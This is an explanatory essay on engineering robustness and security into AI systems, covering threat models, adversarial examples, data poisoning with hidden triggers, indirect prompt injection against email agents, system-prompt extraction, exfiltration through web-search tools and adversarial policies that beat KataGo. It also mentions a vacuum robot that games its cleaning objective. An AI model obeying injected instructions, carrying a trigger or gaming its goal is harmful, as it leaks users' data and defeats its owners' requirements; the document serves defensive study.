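# Robustness and security as engineering requirements for trustworthy algorithms

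## What it means to engineer trust into a system

Robustness and security are two of the properties that people require of an algorithm before they let it make decisions that matter. Robustness means that the algorithm keeps to its specified behaviour when conditions vary. Security means that it does so even when somebody varies the conditions on purpose to make it misbehave. Both matter to anyone who deploys a machine-learning system, because such systems screen luggage, assess loan applications, read email and run code, and each of these tasks gives somebody a reason to cheat.

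An engineer has to identify the adversary and write down what the system must keep doing despite them. The engineer then builds the system to meet those requirements, attacks it to test whether it does, and gives an outside assessor grounds to believe the result. Whether this work produces *trust* is a separate and disputed question, and some philosophers think the word doesn't apply to machines at all.

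### Models, agents and the ways to attack them

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "weapon" and "no weapon". A language model takes in text and produces text.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with access to tools, which are actions the surrounding software will carry out at the model's request, such as sending an email or running code. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished. An agent's mistakes can therefore lead to unintended actions, such as sending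 the wrong email, as well as bad text.

Manipulation is an intentional attempt to make a system violate its specification through its inputs, training data or components. The best-known form against classifiers is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model misclassify it.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction in the material it reads even though the instruction's source had no authority to give it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The sender has no authority over the agent, but the sender's instruction and the user's request both reach the model as text. If the model follows the sender's instruction, it discloses the contract to an outsider.

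In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the weights before the model is finished, so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, someone who supplies photographs for a luggage scanner's training set could label every bag that has a certain sticker as harmless, then use the sticker a year later to get a dangerous bag past the scanner.

All software can have security flaws, but learned models pose an added difficulty because their builders don't know in advance what they will do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate this with a toaster and a chess computer in their Cambridge handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. A toaster's designer can imagine how the bread and the heating element will interact and plan for it. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, could not do this for chess positions because there are far too many, and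 because a machine that only replayed its programmers' preferred moves would have played no better than they did. They gave up predicting individual moves but had justified confidence that the moves would tend to lead towards won positions.

A list of correct outputs is not enough to specify a learned system. The requirement has to be a general statement about behaviour, and if the system faces adversaries, the statement has to hold against every adversary the specifier has decided to consider. Inspecting the model often doesn't show whether it meets the requirement. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, a complicated neural network reaches a judgement. An attacker has an easier job, because they can use an input that works without understanding why it works.

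### Why a low error rate doesn't stop a smuggler

The word "robust" is ambiguous because conditions can vary by chance (bad light, an unusual suitcase, a worn sensor) or because an adversary has chosen them, and a system can cope well with the first kind of variation but hardly at all with the second. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a machine vision system that scans airline luggage for bombs. It has to withstand people who deliberately look for flaws in it, such as a shape that, placed next to a pistol in a bag, stops the scanner from recognising the pistol.

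The source gives no error rate, so this example uses an invented one. If the scanner misses 1 armed bag in 10,000, a smuggler who packs a pistol in the ordinary way has a 0.01% chance of getting through. If a hundred such smugglers try, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%, which most airports would be happy with.

Now suppose a smuggler can get hold of the same scanner and test bags on it in private. If each new arrangement of the bag has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of passing, the probability of finding at least one that works in *n* tries is 1 − (0.9999)ⁿ, which is about 63% after 10,000 tries and about 95% after 30,000. That many tries would take about a month, and a smuggler who has some idea of how the scanner works will need fewer. The search only has to succeed once, because the smuggler can then pack the same bag again or tell others how to pack it, and nearly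 all of those bags will pass. The pass rate has gone from 0.01% to close to 100%, even though the scanner and its measured accuracy haven't changed.

The mistake was to treat 1 in 10,000 as a fact about the scanner alone, when it is an average over the armed bags that happen to turn up. If *m(x)* is 1 when the scanner misses armed bag *x* and 0 when it catches it, the error rate is the mean of *m(x)* over ordinary traffic. An adversary instead picks an *x* for which *m(x)* = 1, and the mean carries almost no information about how hard such an *x* is to find. Two scanners can have the same error rate even if one fails on scattered odd cases that nobody could locate on purpose and the other fails whenever a common kitchen utensil lies across the barrel.

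For the same reason, better accuracy helps less than one would hope. If the error rate falls to 1 in 100,000, the careless smuggler gets through a tenth as often. The patient smuggler, if searching blindly, needs about ten times as long to find an error, but then gets through as often as before.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the scanner's errors are repeatable. If its misses came purely from electronic noise, fresh on every scan, a bag that passed once would have no better chance the next time, and the smuggler's chance would again be 0.01%. A trained classifier usually gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors do repeat, but a real bag shifts on the belt, which is why the figure is "nearly every time" and not "every time". The second assumption is that the smuggler can search for such a bag without being caught. Nearly every failed try at the checkpoint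 ends in an arrest, but failed tries on a stolen copy of the software do not. So nobody can say how secure the scanner is without specifying what the attacker has access to and how many tries the attacker gets, and an engineer has to record those facts in a written account called a threat model.

All this also weakens the most natural reason for relying on a machine, which is that it has worked so far. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes trust that rests only on a record of reliable performance as naive, because it assumes that future events will be like past ones. That assumption is often good enough for chance failures but much worse against an adversary, since the good record may date from a time when nobody was looking for the flaw. A good record is also one reason people put a system in charge of something worth attacking.

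### How security came to be part of "trustworthy AI"

None of this would have surprised a security engineer at any time in the last few decades. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote in a 2014 chapter that robustness against manipulation is an ordinary criterion in information security, "nearly *the* criterion". They complained that it seldom came up in machine-learning journals, which focused more on how an algorithm scales up on larger parallel computers. They listed it with responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and predictability, reasoning that an algorithm that takes over a person's job inherits the job's social requirements. Society expects a human baggage inspector, for example, to be hard to fool and to refuse bribes. The chapter does not explain how to meet these requirements.

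*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, treats security as one of four areas of research on robust AI. Verification is about whether a system provably satisfies its formal requirements. Validity is about whether it was the right system to build, since a system can meet its requirements and still do harm. Security is about preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties. Control is about keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running, so that people can fix what turns out to be wrong. The article was the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures.

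The division is useful partly because the areas depend on each other. In Russell and colleagues' formulation, a verification theorem shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An adversary can be thought of as someone who looks for ways to make φ false. If the proof assumes that nobody places odd shapes next to pistols, a smuggler can do so, and the theorem, though still true, offers no protection. Or ψ itself may be faulty. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible, which therefore dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, indefinitely. This failure requires no attacker, but an attacker could exploit a requirement that loose.

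Russell and colleagues also begin to outline a method. They point to seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and memory) that researchers have mathematically checked against a formal specification. They suggest building AI systems from separate components, so that guarantees about the parts combine into guarantees about the whole. This is promising for security because it allows a strong claim about a system that contains a weak part. They acknowledged that the theory needed to define and compare such designs did not yet exist. Their discussion of near-term security, though, deals mostly with bugs in conventional software and with using AI to detect intrusions. They say little there about tricking a learned model through its inputs, which is the problem with the luggage scanner.

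The European Commission set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. The group published a first draft of its guidelines that December and received more than 500 comments. The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It sets out seven more specific requirements, the second of which is technical robustness and safety. Smuha, who coordinated the group, lists four parts of this requirement in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019): resilience to attack and security; a fall-back plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility.

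So by 2019 resistance to attack was officially part of what "trustworthy" means, at least in a voluntary European document. The guidelines also count the architecture of a system, and the rules and limits that its builders anchor there, among the technical methods for meeting the requirements, which is close to the componentized design of Russell and colleagues. The weak spot is that the second requirement puts accuracy and resilience to attack under one heading. A supplier with an excellent accuracy figure may feel that the heading is mostly taken care of, and the scanner shows why it isn't. (The EU has since given robustness and cybersecurity legal force for high-risk systems, through the AI Act.)

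### Can anyone engineer trust?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. The phrase "trustworthy AI" tends to blur this old distinction. Either can exist without the other, as when people trust swindlers or refuse to trust honest doctors. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws the same distinction for AI and adds that trust depends on context and changes over time. Engineers can work on a system's trustworthiness, but trust is an attitude held by other people.

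That much is fairly uncontroversial. The harder objection is that engineering can't produce trustworthiness either, only reliability. Most philosophers of trust regard it as reliance plus some extra factor. For Annette Baier, whose work started much of the modern debate, the sign of that factor is that trust can be betrayed. A person who relies on an alarm clock that breaks is disappointed but not betrayed.

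Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, turns this into a direct argument against the expert group. On his account, for A to trust B to do something, A must have confidence in B, believe B competent, and be vulnerable to what B does. AI can meet these three conditions. But B must also be capable of betraying A, and A must believe that B acts from goodwill or from a sense of what B ought to do. Ryan argues that AI fails these last two conditions because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. AI does satisfy a thinner "rational" account, which drops these two conditions and treats trust as a bet on B's behaviour, but Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use it, who are the ones to hold responsible. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats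 talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, leave open whether a machine can be an object of trust, but criticise the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In their reading, the proposal treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk" and leaves most of the judging to developers, before the product goes on the market. What counts as acceptable is a value judgement, and citizens may not share the developers' values. They also think institutions have to maintain trustworthiness over time through repeated controls, communication and accountability, so a single assessment before release isn't enough.

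This last point seems clearly right for security, and if anything it could have been made more forcefully. A scanner that catches every known trick in March can fail in June without any change to its code, because somebody has found a new trick.

Laux and colleagues accept that institutions can enforce trustworthiness, through contracts or through audits backed by the threat of sanctions, but nobody can command trust. Even real improvements may fail to earn it. Laux and colleagues cite the UK's decision to require annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, an attempt at openness that seems only to have made the public more suspicious of scientists.

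Several replies defend the idea that AI systems can be trustworthy. *Beyond the algorithm* describes the account of the philosophers Simion and Kelp, who hold that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations. On their view, an artefact gets its obligations from its functions, both those its designer intended and those it has acquired through a history of successful performance. Goodwill strengthens trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it. *Trust in Medical AI* distinguishes trust between humans from trust between humans and AI, and finds a common core in both, part of which is reliance. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* argues that reliance on a certified system is more than bare reliance, because the provider has given an assurance and human regulators oversee the process behind it. That reply fits Ryan's concern quite well, since it involves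 people as well as the system. Still, *Keep Trusting* reports that there is no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy.

Reliability under attack is necessary for well-placed trust whichever theory in the dispute is correct, and whether the trust is placed in the machine or in the people behind it. Every position includes competence or something very like it. Ryan lists competence among the conditions for trust and, for AI, treats it as a question of technological robustness. On Simion and Kelp's account, the scanner's function is to find weapons, and a scanner that overlooks any pistol lying next to the right shape does not have a strong disposition to find them. Someone who thinks that only the airport can be trusted, not the machine, will still think less of an airport that installs such a scanner.

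Security engineering conflicts with the philosophical account of trust on one point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more someone monitors and constrains another person, at least past some threshold, the less they trust that person. Security engineering consists largely of monitoring and constraint. If an owner lets an agent read email but requires approval before it sends any, the owner has decided not to trust it with sending. Security engineers would agree and consider this a success. They call a component "trusted" if it must work correctly for the security property to hold, and they try to have as few of those as possible.

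Reliability under attack is far from sufficient for trust, however. Bostrom and Yudkowsky open their chapter with the example of a bank whose mortgage algorithm is not given applicants' race, yet rejects black applicants who appear just as qualified as the white applicants it accepts. One possible cause is that it uses addresses, and so marks down people who have lived in poor areas. If the bank's security engineers made it impossible for any applicant, broker or intruder to shift the algorithm's decisions, it would still reject the same people, and nobody outside the bank could stop it. Protection against manipulation preserves whatever behaviour was specified, good or bad, and the people at the bank who chose and approved the specification are responsible for that behaviour.

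## Deciding what to protect and from whom

A threat model, for the luggage scanner or any other system, records what needs protecting and what the attacker can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call it an integral part of a defence, because without one a claim of security is usually either trivially false or impossible to refute. A claim to withstand every attacker is false because anyone who can rewrite a classifier's weights can defeat it. If the supplier can instead rule out each attack after seeing it, no attack can disprove the claim.

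Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises threat modelling around four questions: what is being built, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the job was done well. The threat model covers the first two.

### The procedure, in order

Deciding what to protect starts with the assets, meaning whatever the owner would not want lost, leaked or altered. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, lists files, credentials, the agent's memory, the outside services it can reach, the integrity of tool results, and the audit logs. The logs are easy to forget, but an attacker who can edit them can hide the rest of the attack. *Agent libOS* (2026) adds limited resource budgets, since an attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to run up the owner's bill. It helps to note whether each asset's secrecy, correctness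 or availability matters, because a measure that protects one may do nothing for the others.

The next step is to draw the trust boundaries by following each piece of data from where it enters to where it has an effect, and marking every point where it passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) draws three boundaries for agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and accepts third-party extensions. They lie between the network and the agent, between the agent's core and the resources that the language model can reach directly, and between the core and the machine's files. The paper reports that in many current agents of this type, the model, tools, memory and file access all run in the same trust domain, so these boundaries are mostly not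 enforced.

If a designer puts the owner's instructions and a stranger's email in the same prompt, nothing inside the language model enforces a boundary between them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

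The next step is to describe the adversary's goals, access, knowledge and budget. Each goal should be a harm to something on the asset list. Access is what the adversary can read, write or query, and knowledge is what they know about the system. The budget covers money, time and number of tries, and for a classifier it usually also limits how far the adversary may alter an input. Carlini and colleagues write this limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is the largest difference allowed. For images, a common choice is that no pixel may change by more than ε. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, since the attacker only needs the altered program to get past the detector and still do its harm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also separates attackers who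 get a single interaction from those who keep up a campaign over many sessions. The difference is large for an agent with memory, because one successful injection can persist into later sessions.

The fourth step is to state which parts the design trusts, and what it trusts them to do. Pirch and colleagues treat the language model as completely untrusted, and want the system to stay secure whatever the model outputs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, list the model among the trusted parts, although the attack they defend against works by misleading it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Costa and colleagues assume that the adversary hasn't tampered with the model, but don't rely on it to see through a malicious email. If a design's list said just "model: trusted", an assessor would have to guess whether the model was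 trusted to be untampered with or to resist deception. The parts that a design has to trust are called its trusted computing base, and they can include people. *Agent libOS* includes an administrator with direct access to its database, because that person can alter the evidence.

Finally, a threat model should list the threats it excludes and the reason for each. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage computing infrastructure, excludes attacks on the model's training, the safety of what the model tells people, and the hardening of the service that runs the model. Pirch and colleagues exclude attacks on the agent's web management page because research on web security already covers them. That reason is good enough for a paper, but a company also needs to name who will deal with the excluded threat, because attackers can still exploit it. Carlini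 and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't count as breaking the defence, which never claimed to stop it. That is fair to the researcher, but such an attack can still leak a customer's mail.

### Classifying attacks by stage, goal and access

NIST's taxonomy helps specifiers consider more than the attacks they remember from the news. It sorts attacks by life-cycle stage (training or deployment), the attacker's goal, and the access required. The table below follows its categories, with examples from the scanner and from an assistant that reads email.

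| What the attacker controls | Stage | Attacks this allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training | Data poisoning | A supplier of photographs labels every bag with a certain sticker as harmless |
| The model's weights | Training | Model poisoning | Someone offers a free model with a hidden trigger in it |
| The training code | Training | Backdoors, among others | Someone alters an open-source library that the training run uses |
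| Inputs to the finished model | Deployment | Adversarial examples | A smuggler lays an odd shape next to the pistol |
| Queries to the finished model | Deployment | Searching for errors, copying the model, getting round its restrictions | A smuggler tests bags on a rented copy of the scanner |
| Documents the model will read | Deployment | Indirect prompt injection | A stranger emails instructions to the assistant |

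An attack may require the kinds of control listed in more than one row. The sticker attack requires control of both the training photographs and the bag at the checkpoint, so the airport can stop it at either point.

Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into availability (stopping others from using the system), integrity (making it produce what the attacker wants) and privacy (extracting data or details of the model). For generative systems, including language models, they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. The same access can serve several goals. A stranger who can email an assistant may try to make it forward private mail, leave facts out of a summary, or start a slow task that ties it up.

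In direct prompting, the attacker is the system's main user, whereas in indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. A team that considers only indirect prompt injection will trust the user at every security boundary.

The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, but not conventional break-ins, which fall under conventional security. A threat model based on the taxonomy alone would therefore miss threats such as a stolen administrator password. The taxonomy also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

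### What to assume the attacker knows

Kerckhoffs's principle, named after a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers, is that security must not depend on keeping the design secret. Designs leak because staff leave and attackers can buy the product, and a leaked design is hard to replace quickly. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by assuming that the adversary knows how the defence works, even if the adversary can't see inside the model. They see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know that a defence exists.

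A system can legitimately rely on some secrets, such as cryptographic keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the owner can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

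The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model, tends to fail the second condition. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. A defence that depends on keeping the system prompt secret is therefore poor.

The model's weights are a harder case. Many owners keep them private, and Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that need no inside knowledge the most practical kind. But an owner can't quickly replace leaked weights, and some attacks developed on openly available models also work on closed ones. It seems reasonable to assume that a particular attacker lacks the weights if the threat model includes that assumption and describes what happens when it stops being true. Designing for an attacker who has the weights is safer, because a system that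 withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand one who knows less but has the same access and budget, while the reverse doesn't follow.

### A worked example: the email assistant

Suppose a company gives each employee an AI assistant that reads their mailbox and calendar and can send messages in their name. A typical request, close to one that Costa and colleagues use, is to summarise the week's mail about a project and send the summary to a manager. The adversary is an outsider who can send the employee mail but can't change the assistant's code or the employee's requests.

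| Step | Entry | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Contents of the mailbox and calendar; the power to send messages as the employee; correct summaries; the action log; the assistant's running time | An outsider could profit from the first two, and without the log nobody could reconstruct a leak |
| Trust boundaries | Where text from mail or the calendar enters the model's input; where a request to send a message leaves the model | Outsiders write mail, and their invitations can land in the calendar |
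| Adversary's goals | Get private mail sent out; have a false message sent to a colleague; distort a summary; tie up the assistant | One breach of privacy, two of integrity, one of availability |
| Access | Can send messages, attachments and invitations; sees any message the assistant sends them | Anyone with the employee's address can do this |
| Knowledge | The whole design, including the system prompt and tool list, but no passwords and no mailbox contents | Kerckhoffs's principle; the company can change passwords, and the mailbox is what it is protecting |
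| Budget | 1,000 messages over three months; unlimited rehearsal on a copy of the assistant | Mail costs almost nothing, and the attacker can rehearse unseen |
| Trusted | The employee's requests; the software that carries out tool calls; the mail server; the weights, to be as the supplier delivered them | The model is *not* trusted to ignore instructions in mail |
| Left out | Poisoned weights; an employee who attacks the assistant; a stolen employee password | Purchasing checks the supplier; the assistant can reach only what its employee can; the login team handles passwords |

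The boundary in the second row also covers mail from colleagues, since a colleague may forward a stranger's text without reading it closely. The assistant will therefore have to treat all internal mail as untrusted, even though most of it is harmless.

### How threat models go wrong

An outsider can put text into the employee's calendar by sending an invitation, but a first draft might well list the calendar as trusted because it belongs to the employee. Costa and colleagues give a search of a corporate database as an example of a tool that returns trusted data, which is right only if no outsider can write to the database. If the company copies complaints from its website into the database, anyone can write to it. An agent's memory has the same weakness, since it may contain a summary of an earlier malicious message, and so does training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers buying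 web domains that a published dataset lists as sources and replacing the content there. To find such mistakes before an attacker does, the company can send a harmless, unusual phrase through every public form and address and then search the trusted sources for it.

Leaving the malicious user out of the table was defensible because the assistant could reach only what its employee could. Now suppose the company connects it to a shared personnel archive through a single account that can open every file. An employee can then ask for a colleague's salary, so the reason for the exclusion no longer holds. In the logs, this looks like properly logged-in people receiving documents they couldn't have opened themselves. The problem can be spotted earlier in the test plan, if every simulated attack is in the mail and none is in the employee's own request.

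Adding a tool can make a correct threat model out of date. Web search reads pages, but requesting a page also sends data out. Vassilev and colleagues report injections that make a model put private data into a request to an address the attacker controls. Adding web search would therefore give the assistant a second way to send messages, which the table doesn't list. Additions can also enlarge the trusted part of the system. In *Agent libOS*, turning on the optional graphical interface adds it and all the software it depends on to the trusted computing base.

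OpenClaw-style agents make this worse because they can install third-party extensions, called skills, from marketplaces that offer over a million of them. Pirch and colleagues report that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. The problem shows up as a mismatch between the tools in the running configuration and those in the threat model, which a script can check for at every release.

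The last error is to set the attacker's budget by what is convenient to test. Many evaluations try each attack once, but a language model may respond differently to the same input the next time, and an outsider with an email account can repeat an attack. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks on agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. One sign of this error is a budget that matches a feature of the test setup, such as the size of the test set or the length of an overnight run. Another is a success rate that is still rising when the tries run out.

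Threat models for image classifiers often limit how much an attacker can change the pixels, because that limit is convenient. Carlini and colleagues defend its use in research because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, but they concede that it matches real threats poorly. For example, a smuggler has no reason to keep the changes to the image small and can put a shoe on top of the pistol.

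## Writing the property as a requirement that can be tested

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. The requirement adds what the system must still do under such an attack and how often it may fail, stated precisely enough that a test could detect a failure. The people writing the requirement therefore have to choose which error rate to limit, and the rate that machine-learning teams usually report is wrong for this purpose.

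### Two ways to average the same errors

Take a classifier *f*, an input *x* and its correct label *y*. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number for how bad the classifier's answer is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected risk is the average loss over inputs as they normally arrive, which statisticians describe with a probability distribution D:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], for (x, y) drawn from D

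For the worst-case risk, let A(x) be the set of altered versions of *x* that the threat model allows, including *x* itself. For each input, one finds the alteration that causes the largest loss, and then averages those largest losses:

R_worst(f) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in A(x) ], for (x, y) drawn from D

Suppose an airport has 1,000 test bags, each containing a pistol, and each bag can be arranged in 100 ways, including the way its owner packed it. (The numbers are invented.) The scanner misses 2 of the bags however they are arranged. It misses another 598 in just one odd arrangement each, never the owner's, and always catches the remaining 400. The expected risk, with the bags arranged as their owners packed them, is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The worst-case risk is 600/1,000, or 60%, because 600 of the bags each have at least one arrangement that the scanner misses.

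A team that rearranged the bags at random would do little better at finding the problem. Scanning every arrangement once would give 2 × 100 + 598 = 798 misses in 100,000 scans, so the scanner would miss about 0.8% of random arrangements. The team could truthfully report that the scanner is robust to chance variation in packing.

Worst-case risk is the better quantity to limit, but it has weaknesses. A(x) is usually far too large to search completely, so testing with attacks gives only a lower bound on the risk. The formula also averages over ordinary bags, whereas a smuggler chooses the bag as well as the arrangement. If only 10 bags in 1,000 had a weak arrangement, the worst-case risk would be 1%, but a smuggler who knew which ten they were would choose one of them. Finally, a low figure covers only the alterations in A(x). *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness,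 observes that defences tend to counter specific attacks, while an attacker needs only one undefended route.

### What happened to a superhuman Go program

The gap between the two risks might close as systems get better. The board game Go is a good place to check, because average strength there ought to carry over to strength against an attacker. The best programs play far better than people, they learn by playing against themselves, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

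*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They assumed an attacker who could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before the strongest one.

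KataGo combines its network with a search through possible continuations, measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines per move. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary lost all 1,000 games it played after the researchers blocked its trick with a hand-written rule.

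So the researchers trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the protected KataGo and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary one, both at 4,096 visits per move. They estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

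The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo misjudges. For most of a lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99%, so a low-confidence alarm would not have gone off in time. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without computer help, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and said he couldn't be confident of doing it consistently.

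KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions of the troublesome type. The existing adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks with Wu's defence and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board less locally, in case the old design was the cause of the vulnerability. The table gives the results of newly trained attackers, and the attackers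 differ from row to row.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on weak positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on weak positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on weak positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
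| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the 65% attacker fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But the 91% attacker still needed only 6% of the compute spent on the network it beat, and the 81% attacker less than 5%.

Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explained that KataGo's weak positions come in an enormous number of variants, all rare in the games it plays against itself, and that learning some variants doesn't teach it the rest. During training, an attacker finds one or two variants that work and gains little by looking for others. Repairing the weaknesses that the last attacker found is therefore weak evidence that the next one will find none.

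Training against a varied population of opponents, which Wang and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy, seems to help but not solve the problem. In experiments on a different two-player game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that almost all the agents trained with two-player methods, including methods of this kind, were harder to exploit than an agent trained with a single-player method. However, an opponent trained specifically to exploit them eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

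In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the known problem positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable on all positions of this type. The KataGo project released a stronger network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that a newer transformer design has followed. The win rates above come from older networks and may not apply to these. Still, the vision transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume that a new design has removed the weakness.

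Tseng and colleagues define a Go program as robust if it makes no game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, if training an attacker to beat it takes a lot of compute, and if it can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. They don't require it to be unbeatable, since no practical program can play perfectly. The compute criterion is easy to turn into a requirement, such as "no attacker trained with less than a tenth of the defender's compute wins more than 5% of games at 512 visits". The December 2023 network clearly fails this requirement.

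### Assumptions and guarantees

A requirement of this kind fits the formula of Russell and colleagues, in which behaviour ψ is guaranteed if assumptions φ about the environment hold. In a security requirement, φ comes from the threat model, and ψ must hold against every adversary that φ allows.

Adding assumptions to φ makes ψ easier to satisfy. "Only the airport's engineers can change the scanner's software" is a reasonable assumption because the airport can enforce and check it. Anything the attacker controls, such as what lies next to the pistol, belongs instead among the attacks that the system must withstand.

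If φ is false, the guarantee no longer holds, and Russell and colleagues point out that meeting ψ may then cause the harm. Suppose a company requires its assistant to carry out every request from an employee's account, on the assumption that only the employee can log in. If an intruder gets the password, the assistant will meet its specification by obeying the intruder. A requirement should therefore also include a fallback for when someone detects that an assumption has failed. A proof also can't show that ψ was the right property to require, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check it against, so people have to read the requirement and argue about it.

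Conventional program verification proves M ⊨ P, meaning that program M satisfies property P. Jeannette Wing, in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), extends this to D, M ⊨ P, where M can be a learned model and D describes the data. A learned model's behaviour depends on data in a way that ordinary code's doesn't, so a claim about the model is incomplete until someone specifies which data the claim covers.

For the scanner, D can't just be the airport's archive of old X-ray images, because P has to hold for bags that nobody has packed yet. For P to hold against a smuggler, D also has to include whatever the smuggler could pack, so describing the data partly means describing the adversary. *Never trust, always verify* (2022) lists new threat models, attacks on whole systems, and techniques for writing specifications among the open problems Wing identified.

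### Properties of one run and of two

"The assistant never sends a secret outside the company" is a property of a single run. An auditor can search the outgoing messages in one session's log and report a violation if the secret appears. Software can also enforce the property during the run by blocking any message that contains the secret.

But a message can reveal a secret without containing it. Suppose an outsider invites the employee to lunch and gets the assistant to accept only if the mailbox mentions a merger. When the assistant accepts, the outsider learns about the merger, though nothing in the session's log looks wrong. Detecting the leak requires comparing this session with an otherwise identical one in which the mailbox doesn't mention a merger, and seeing that the reply changes.

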